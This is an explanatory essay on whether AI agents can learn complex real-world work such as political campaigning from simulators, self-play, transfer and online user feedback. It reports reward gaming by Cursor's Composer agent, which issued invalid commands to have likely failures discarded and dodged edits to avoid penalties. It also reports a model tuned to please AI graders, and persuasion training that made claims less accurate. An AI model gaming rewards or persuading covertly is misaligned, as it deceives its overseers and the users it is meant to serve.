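Researchers can't reset a voter as they would a simulator, so they randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or one about a neutral topic and compare the two groups' averages. If enough people take part, the groups should be similar at the start, so the comparison provides much of the information a reset would.

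### Persuading one person

The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

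| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. It answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

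The AI could also persuade people to donate money. After a chat about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign that used such conversations in spring would have little of that effect left by November.

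### Training a model to persuade

Those models were told to persuade but had no special training for it. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what training adds. The researchers used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

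This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. A small model with 8 billion parameters improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The reward model raised the leading commercial models by only 0.6 points. Imitating the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing, and tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, as one would expect when the reward measures only changes of opinion.

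The reward model selected replies but didn't train the persuader through repeated attempts. A developer could train a persuader that way with real people. A full *CUA-Gym* run makes about 2 million attempts, and 2 million nine-minute conversations would take 300,000 hours. Paying participants £12 an hour, roughly the rate in the debating experiment, would cost £3.6 million, which a large AI company could afford. The comparisons would be noisier than in a clone, because the 16 attempts would involve 16 different people instead of 16 identical starts.

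Simulated listeners are even cheaper. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade a single listener, which was another language model. It reports that the gains held with two other listeners, so the persuader hadn't just learned one model's quirks. But those listeners were also language models. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) gives its simulated listeners changing personalities and leaves practice with real users to future work.

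A developer would also have to choose what to reward, and changes in opinion may be the wrong choice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 14,779 people that used AI conversations to promote real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

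Campaigns need to change minds and raise turnout. An agent trained to change as many opinions as possible could become very good at winning arguments with opponents while neglecting supporters who might not vote.

### Getting people to listen

In these experiments, people were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

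- One group's assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary assistant throughout.
- A third used the ordinary assistant and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers then treated a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were on a ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

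One reason is that the argument seldom came up. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. But even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, it raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument.

The argument was also weak when people did receive it. Adjusting for those who never received it roughly doubles the estimated effect, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. A more forceful assistant might have persuaded more people, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

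A method's total effect is roughly the share of voters it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. If 1% of voters had an open conversation that moved support by 21 points, the overall result would move by 0.21 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates receiving a message from accepting it. In single-conversation experiments, every participant receives the message, so an agent trained on these experiments would learn nothing about getting voters to start talking.

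### From persuasion to votes

Choosing a candidate also differs from judging an unfamiliar policy. In US trials by Lin and colleagues, a six-minute chat moved support for presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost. That effect is large for a political message, but much smaller than the effects on policy opinions.

Ordinary campaigning appears to have little effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on methods such as canvassing and advertising with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect was zero.

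Some groups of voters can respond even when the average effect is zero. Working America, a campaign organisation, ran experiments early in the race to find such groups and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). At that rate, about 1,550 conversations would have produced Lyndon Johnson's 87-vote margin in the 1948 run-off.

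Campaigns need such experiments because professional judgement is a poor substitute. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public to predict which messages would work. Across 172 messages on 21 issues, the professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

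This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise, because campaign professionals rarely find out what effect a particular message had. Experiments can provide that feedback. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which. An AI agent could be very good at testing many messages and keeping the best, and it would need only a budget for surveys to do this, not a simulated electorate.

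### How simulated voters work

A simulated electorate would be useful for the choices that a campaign can't test on a sample, such as which candidate to run. Companies already offer campaigns focus groups of AI-generated voters, a trend discussed by Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. A typical simulation works like this:

1. The researchers divide the electorate into small groups by characteristics such as age, education, race, state and past vote, and estimate how many people each contains.
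2. They write descriptions of imaginary voters from these groups. Some add a life story or recent news.
3. A language model reads each description and estimates how likely that person is to vote, and for whom.
4. The researchers combine the answers, giving larger groups more weight.

If group *c* contains *N*_c people, of whom a share *t*_c vote and a share *p*_c of those voters choose the candidate, the candidate's predicted share is

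Σ *N*_c *t*_c *p*_c / Σ *N*_c *t*_c

Turnout can change a candidate's lead even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of adults belong to a group in which 40% support the candidate, and the other 40% belong to a group in which 70% do. If half of each group votes, the candidate wins 52% to 48%. If turnout in the second group rises to 60%, the lead grows from 4 points to almost 7.

Researchers can check a simulation against the overall result, subgroup results, or the answers individuals gave to the same questions. The overall result is the easiest to match because errors about different people can cancel out. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulation came within about four points of Donald Trump's overall approval rating, but it wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of him would approve. Verasight sells surveys of real people,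 so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors.

### What the simulations got right and wrong

Simulations run after an election are hard to judge because the model's training data may include the result. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares two simulations of the 2024 presidential election that used different models as voters. One predicted the winner correctly in 46 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), and the other in 47. Repeating the 2020 winners would have given 45, because only six states changed parties between 2020 and 2024. The simulation with 47 correct winners had the larger average error in vote share, 6.5 points compared with 3.1.

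Predictions made before an election are better evidence. Chua's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024) describes how the start-up Aaru builds thousands of artificial voters from census and other data, gives each one hundreds of personality traits, and feeds them news that such people might read. In June 2024, Aaru predicted a New York congressional primary to within 371 votes, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024). That November, it predicted Kamala Harris would narrowly win the presidency. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that most of Aaru's predictions were wrong, though it was nearly perfect on Nebraska. A later simulation of a New York mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, according to Fortune (2026).

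These results are weak evidence either way. The presidential race was close enough that a good method could have picked the wrong winner. A very close match in one primary could be luck, especially if a company publicises its best results. A fair test needs a published method and a set of races chosen in advance.

For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters for each of 14 competitive Senate races in the November 2026 US midterms. They fixed their predictions five weeks before the vote.

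| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulated voters did 1.9 points worse than polls, a small gap for a method that interviews nobody. The gap is uncertain because races in the same year tend to swing together, so these 14 provide less evidence than 14 independent races would. The model got the direction of most differences between groups right but underestimated their size. It did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, who are often the voters a campaign most wants to understand.

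A simulation of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their artificial voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, while the polling average was 8.7. According to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), the actual lead was about 14 points, so the simulation and the polls both missed by about five. Morris, a co-author of the Verasight report, thinks wrong assumptions about turnout caused most of the polls' error.

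One simulation leaned too far towards Republicans and the other too far towards Democrats, though they covered different races. Seemingly minor choices, such as how much news to supply, can therefore matter as much as how the voters are described. An agent that practised in either simulation would start with a misleading estimate of its candidate's support.

### Predicting an action nobody has tried

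A campaign manager needs to know what would change the result, which is a different question from who is ahead. If *Y*(*a*) is the vote share after action *a* and *Y*(0) is the share without it, the effect of the action is

Δ(*a*) = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(0)

A simulator that forecasts elections poorly could still estimate the effect of a campaign action well. If it puts the Democratic share five points too high both with and without the action, the error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. Conversely, a simulator in which everyone votes as they did last time might forecast many races quite accurately but be useless for estimating effects, because it would give every speech and advertisement an effect of zero.

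An election simulator would also need to be much more accurate. Campaign effects are often around a point or less, so if the simulator's error differs by even one point between runs with and without an action, a harmful action can look helpful.

There is some evidence that simulated people can predict the direction of effects. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with language models as the participants. The effects went in the same direction as they had with people, though their size could be inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the models to pick ideas to test on people. The original experiments date from 2022, so the findings may have been in the models' training data.

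In a less encouraging comparison by Bisbee and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), simulated survey answers matched the population's averages but varied too little. Nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from the real ones, and in a third of cases the relationship was reversed. An agent looking for the best strategy would rely on those relationships to decide whom to approach and what to say.

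In 1948 Lyndon Johnson toured Texas by helicopter, then a novelty in campaigning. A simulator built from earlier Texas races would have included no candidate who traveled that way. Its designer could have asked a language model how farmers would react, and the answer might have been right, but checking it would have required landing a helicopter in a few towns.

### Diplomacy, a simulator with only the people missing

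The board game Diplomacy shows what goes wrong when everything except human behaviour can be simulated perfectly. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. Players usually can't win without help, so they form alliances and eventually break them. A computer can apply the rules exactly, reset the board and run as many games as a developer wants.

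*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, a 2021 paper by Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, describes agents that learned to play Diplomacy without messages by playing only against copies of themselves. This training produced superhuman play in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game the agent learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. The Meta team later reported that such agents also did poorly in games with several people.

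The difference comes from the number of players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies offer no such guarantee with seven players, and different groups can settle on different conventions, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. Copies of the same agent may all recognise a move as an offer of alliance when a person would see it as an attack. Playing millions more games between copies won't correct this, because they all share the mistake.

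In 2022 the researchers added human play, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people's moves. During self-play, the new agent then chose a policy π that maximised, in simplified form,

*Q*(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where *Q* is the expected score. The second term is the same kind of penalty that RLVR uses to keep a model near its earlier version, but here it keeps the agent near human behaviour. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, while their expected scores are 0.20 and 0.25. With λ = 0.05, the agent chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. A moderate value lets the agent improve on people without becoming incomprehensible to them.

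The researchers entered two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a measure of skill that accounts for opponents' strength.

The team then worked on the full game, in which players negotiate. Its agent Cicero learned to write messages by training on the almost 13 million messages in about 40,000 human games. In 40 online games in 2022, it averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

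Diplomacy therefore supports part of Patel's argument, because a perfect simulator of the rules was not enough when success depended on people. But the agents did not need to learn everything from scarce experience with people. They learned the conventions from a fixed collection of human games and practiced through self-play.

Election campaigns have no collection comparable to the Diplomacy records, which contain every order in every game and the position in which the player gave it. Election archives have plenty of results and speeches but few complete records of what a campaign knew, considered and decided. Diplomacy also has a fixed scoring rule, whereas voters decide what they want from a candidate and can change their minds during the race.

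### Rivals who copy and counter

Narayanan's point that an AI gives no edge if every rival uses it also applies to campaigns. Both sides could become far more persuasive than any campaign today without either gaining votes.

How long an advantage lasts depends on how easily a rival can copy it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters in their experiment two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and see its instructions and what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. People can't easily copy an advantage that depends on typing speed, but a rival campaign could use the same model.

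Opponents can also respond without copying, by rebutting a claim, changing the subject or attacking the candidate for using a chatbot. A message that tested well may therefore do worse once voters have heard the reply. A single-conversation experiment doesn't measure this, because participants don't hear an opponent's reply afterwards.

Self-play could supply the missing opponent but not the voters, just as it couldn't supply a company's customers. If simulated voters were too easily swayed by long lists of facts, two copies of an agent campaigning against each other would both learn to produce longer lists, and each would seem to face a strong opponent.

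## Whether practice in simulators carries over to other skills

An agent wouldn't need simulated voters if it could learn to campaign by practising other tasks. According to Patel, the leading AI companies are counting on this kind of transfer. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments and expect the models to develop general habits, such as making a plan, recovering from an error, and keeping a vague project moving for weeks. If they are right, such a model would give Lyndon Johnson good advice on Texas politics in 1948 without ever having practised an election.

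Another part of the bet is that a model may learn quickly within a session, from what is in its context window, even if it gains little from most of its practice in training. Employees often need six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of work, a model might learn a job within it, as a new employee does.

An agent trained on thousands of simulated applications will probably learn some general habits. Memorising where the buttons are brings almost no reward across so many applications, while checking whether the last action worked helps in nearly all of them, so training should favour checking. But training can only favour habits that its environments reward. If nobody in them bluffs or changes their mind, training gives the agent no incentive to learn how to deal with people who do.

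### From new tasks to new kinds of work

Gains tend to be smaller on tests that differ more from the training. The Echoverse agent, for example, improved much more in clones it had practised in than on public websites.

An experiment in DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model gives further evidence about what kind of practice transfers. The company used AI agents to generate more than 1,800 small environments, each with its own data, tools and checks. One task was to plan a trip that met a long list of conditions. After a copy of the model was trained by reinforcement learning on these synthetic tasks alone, its scores rose substantially on outside benchmarks that covered customer service and other tool-using tasks. A related model whose reinforcement learning had covered only programming and web search did not improve on the same benchmarks.

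This result partly supports the idea that practice in simulators carries over to other skills. Practice in invented settings helped the model with tools and tasks it hadn't seen, so it had learned more than the details of those settings. But practice in programming and web search, which also involve planning, using tools and recovering from errors, didn't help with a related kind of office work, so any general habits the model formed there weren't enough. The variety of the environments probably mattered more than the amount of practice, as the companies' plan assumes, but this also means that training for a field may require environments fairly close to it.

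Mathematics gives a more hopeful example. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) trained copies of one model on mathematics only. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. The paper also examined more than 20 published models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried their gains to other areas. The training method may therefore determine whether a skill carries over. But the other areas were mostly tests with known answers, such as science questions and programming, and none required an agent to deal with a customer over a month.

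### Work that people have to judge

Passing an automatic check doesn't always mean that the work is good. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems. Maintainers may care whether the code is easy to read and fits the rest of the project, which a test of whether it runs doesn't measure.

Research inside AI companies includes both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarises the success rates by task type that OpenAI published in November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour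 tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models master work that can be checked automatically. Inference code either gives the right output or doesn't, and a program can time how fast it runs, so it should be well suited to practice in simulators. Perhaps these tasks were harder than the others. But models evidently don't master every field that suits such practice, and some failures in less checkable fields may also have ordinary causes, such as task difficulty.

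METR added tasks that call for judgement to its measurements in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

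Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project CRUX asked agents to do open-ended AI research and gave the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who "unambiguously" rejected them. This is good evidence of a gap, since the agents had to choose what to study as well as run the experiments. One round of reviews can't show that the gap is growing, but the researchers plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, and those results could show whether it is.

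Kapoor and colleagues have doubts about open-ended work, but they call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the useful questions start with this delay, such as how to make trials faster without making them less safe. So even a model that transferred its skills perfectly might change a field slowly. Faster trials would shorten the delay and also give the model earlier feedback on whether its drugs worked.

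### Choosing between research proposals

One skill that a program can't check is recognising a promising idea. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested it by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They built the test like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals in answer to each research question.
2. Four experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.
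3. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points.

This left 92 pairs. The discussion and the confidence filter made a large difference. Before them, the researchers' preferences had an estimated agreement of only 53%, barely better than chance. On the final pairs, other researchers' scores would pick the same winner an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

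Fable 5 therefore agreed with the researchers on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would average 46, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so the model's lead could be luck. It agreed on about 16 fewer pairs than people did, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, so what they had learned from other kinds of work hadn't given them these researchers' taste.

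The test may make models look worse than they are. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also scored 69% on a set of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. This may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

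Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Almost all the models they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to rank those models reliably.

These results all come from finished models, and none compares a model before and after practice in simulators. A model's weakness might therefore come from its pre-training, from too little variety in its practice, or from the way the testers used it. The results from the real shops in San Francisco and Stockholm, which are evidence about work lasting months, have the same limitation.

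### What the companies' own choices suggest

Critics of the bet often point to how AI companies spend their money. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, this practice would soon be pointless, so the companies must expect weak generalization.

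Reed also cites Mechanize's description of its work. At the company, which sells such environments, one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. This seems closer to correcting failures one at a time than to producing a general worker.

But the bet requires thousands of varied environments, so a company that believed in it would buy them too, and the existence of the supply chain doesn't show whether general habits are forming. The useful evidence would be how much practice and engineering each new skill takes. If general habits are forming, the five-hundredth kind of office work should need much less practice than the fifth. If each new kind still needs a week of engineering and as many attempts as before, the habits aren't carrying over.

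Patel also considers a commercial explanation. Even a model that could learn Excel on the job might as well learn it once in training, so that millions of users don't each have to wait. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs depend on details of one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and no one will build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

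Patel also doubts that money alone can make the method general. Toby Ord estimates, from published results for OpenAI's o-series models, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computing to produce an improvement like the one from one GPT generation to the next. Patel elsewhere imagines companies raising their spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion, which is at most a thousandfold increase, far short of a million. However, Ord's estimate is based on a few public charts of models that are now old, and it assumes that developers keep using computing in much the same way.

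### A remark about context length

Patel sees another hint of weak transfer in an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Explaining why models often do worse with very long contexts, Amodei said that a developer might train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones, and "maybe you get these degradations". Patel takes this to suggest that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones. If so, practice on office tasks would do little to prepare it to build a company.

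This inference is weak, as Patel partly admits. A long context is different from a long horizon. A question about a 500-page contract has a very long context but may need only one decision, while an agent in Vending-Bench makes decisions for a simulated year with a much shorter context by writing itself notes. A model can fail on long contexts because its training never required it to connect passages so far apart. The usual remedy is to train with longer contexts, and that failure doesn't show whether habits such as planning carry over to new fields.

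A direct test would need fairly few resources. A developer could train one copy of a model only on tasks of up to an hour and another on tasks of up to a day, using the same amount of computing for each. If the first copy also improved at day-long tasks, Patel's reading of the remark would be wrong.

### What models already know

Defenders of the bet can reply that pre-training already supplies a model's knowledge of the world. A leading model's training data includes campaign memoirs, negotiation manuals and the histories of many failed companies. Reinforcement learning may only need to teach the model to use this knowledge, which should take far less practice than learning politics from nothing.

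According to Reed, Amodei repeatedly defends his position by pointing to the early history of pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned only to predict text from a wide range of web pages, but could then attempt summaries and translations without specific training in either. On this view, reinforcement learning is at a similar stage, and wider training will bring wider abilities. Reed considers the analogy weak. GPT-2's training was broader than its single objective suggests, because web text already included summaries, translations and arguments of many kinds, while reinforcement learning environments contain only what somebody has built.

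A model may also have trouble applying what it has read. Players have written plenty of strategy advice for the card game Dominion, and Claude can produce convincing advice too, but Reed finds that Claude doesn't play the game very well. Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner, so practice could probably solve this problem. A model running a Senate campaign would have read advice but wouldn't have had that kind of practice.

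### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

The other main reply is that models keep learning to complete longer tasks. METR estimates that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, a model that can do tasks that take a person 16 hours would go through six doublings in two years and reach tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

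METR's time horizon trend seems sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The individual time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling above half an hour is therefore more impressive than the same doubling below it.

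But these are mainly software tasks with checkable results, and models seem to do less well on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap has been growing. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because the comparison converts one kind of benchmark score into another.

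Results on ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging for the bet on learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. According to *OpenAI翻车！*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November 2026. On the 25 public games, it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline. This is close to what the companies hope for, a model that learns an unfamiliar task from a handful of attempts. However, the games are short and their rules stay fixed.

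The same model has done badly on some work without those properties. The Chinese report adds that one early test ran for seven days without making any progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If that last observation is right, practice has taught the model to please the grader, and that habit does carry over to other work. In a campaign manager, the habit could mean pursuing good poll results at the expense of winning the election.

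### An experiment that would decide it

To measure transfer properly, a developer would have to control what a model practises. The developer could start with copies of one pre-trained model, so that every copy has the same initial knowledge. A "narrow" copy would practise 10 kinds of simulated work, and a "broad" copy would make the same number of attempts spread over 1,000 kinds. Neither copy would train in certain held-out fields, such as negotiation and research planning. A "specialist" copy would practise in one of these fields.

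All the copies would then work in the excluded field, with real people on the other side or judging the results. The share of the specialist's improvement that the broad copy achieves is

*T* = (*S*_broad − *S*_start) / (*S*_specialist − *S*_start)

where *S* is the score of each copy and *S*_start is the score before any of this practice. If the model starts at 40% in negotiations, the broad copy reaches 46% and the specialist 60%, then *T* is 0.3. The narrow copy is there to show whether variety caused the gain. If it also reaches 46%, the other 990 kinds of work added nothing.

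The trend in *T* matters more than any single value, so the developer should train further copies on 30, 100 and 300 kinds of work and see whether *T* keeps rising or levels off. A steady rise would suggest that training in more environments could eventually teach skills in fields that nobody can simulate. If *T* levelled off at 0.3, companies would need real experience for most of what remains.

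Measuring only first attempts could miss the most important effect, which is that practice may make a model learn faster. Each copy of the model should therefore get ten attempts at the same unfamiliar job in one session, with its earlier results in view. Two copies might both start at 40%, with only the broadly trained one improving to 60% by the tenth attempt.

The test would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 380 attempts by each copy. With 92 items, as in TASTE, a developer could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, although comparing the copies on identical items would help somewhat. An AI company could afford several hundred negotiations or judged proposals.

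Testing work that lasts for months is the expensive part. The developer could remove every simulated business from the training of the narrow and broad copies, then give them matched sets of real vending machines to run for a year. If the broad copy earned clearly more, it would have learned something about running a business from practice on other things, and Patel's argument would lose its most important premise.

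## Learning from scarce real experience

If practice on other work doesn't teach a model to run a shop, the model has to learn from real shops, where outcomes are slow and expensive to obtain. Developers can get more out of this experience by pooling feedback from a huge number of users, training on records of past events, moving what a model learned during one working session into its parameters, or letting the model practise in a simulator it builds from what it has seen.

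### Feedback from millions of users

Some real outcomes arrive so quickly, and are so alike, that a developer can collect enough of them to train a model without a simulator. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. In September 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

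The training program receives the code, the suggestion and the programmer's response, and uses them to update one model that all users share. Suppose the engineers want the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, *p*, is above 25%. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

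0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

Each update changes what the model suggests, so the next update needs user responses to the new version. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect those responses, during which users sent roughly 25 to 33 million requests. At that rate, the 7,700 attempts needed to distinguish a 10% success rate from 12% would arrive in less than two seconds, if every request produced a suggestion. Unlike rollouts in a clone, programmers' requests never start from identical code, but with this much data the differences average out.

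The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming users did the same amount of programming, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing them fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

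The agent also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulator, provided the reward captures what users want. The reward didn't do so in the second case, and the engineers caught the problem because they were also monitoring how often the agent edited code.

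Pooling works less well as tasks get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects agents that work alone for hours to get fewer, though clearer, responses. Pooling also works badly when each user needs the model to learn something different. Patel notes that the successful online-learning products so far have all taught a model the same thing across millions of users. But an agent in one company may need to learn who approves refunds there, which comes up a few times a year and differs from company to company.

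### Replaying the past

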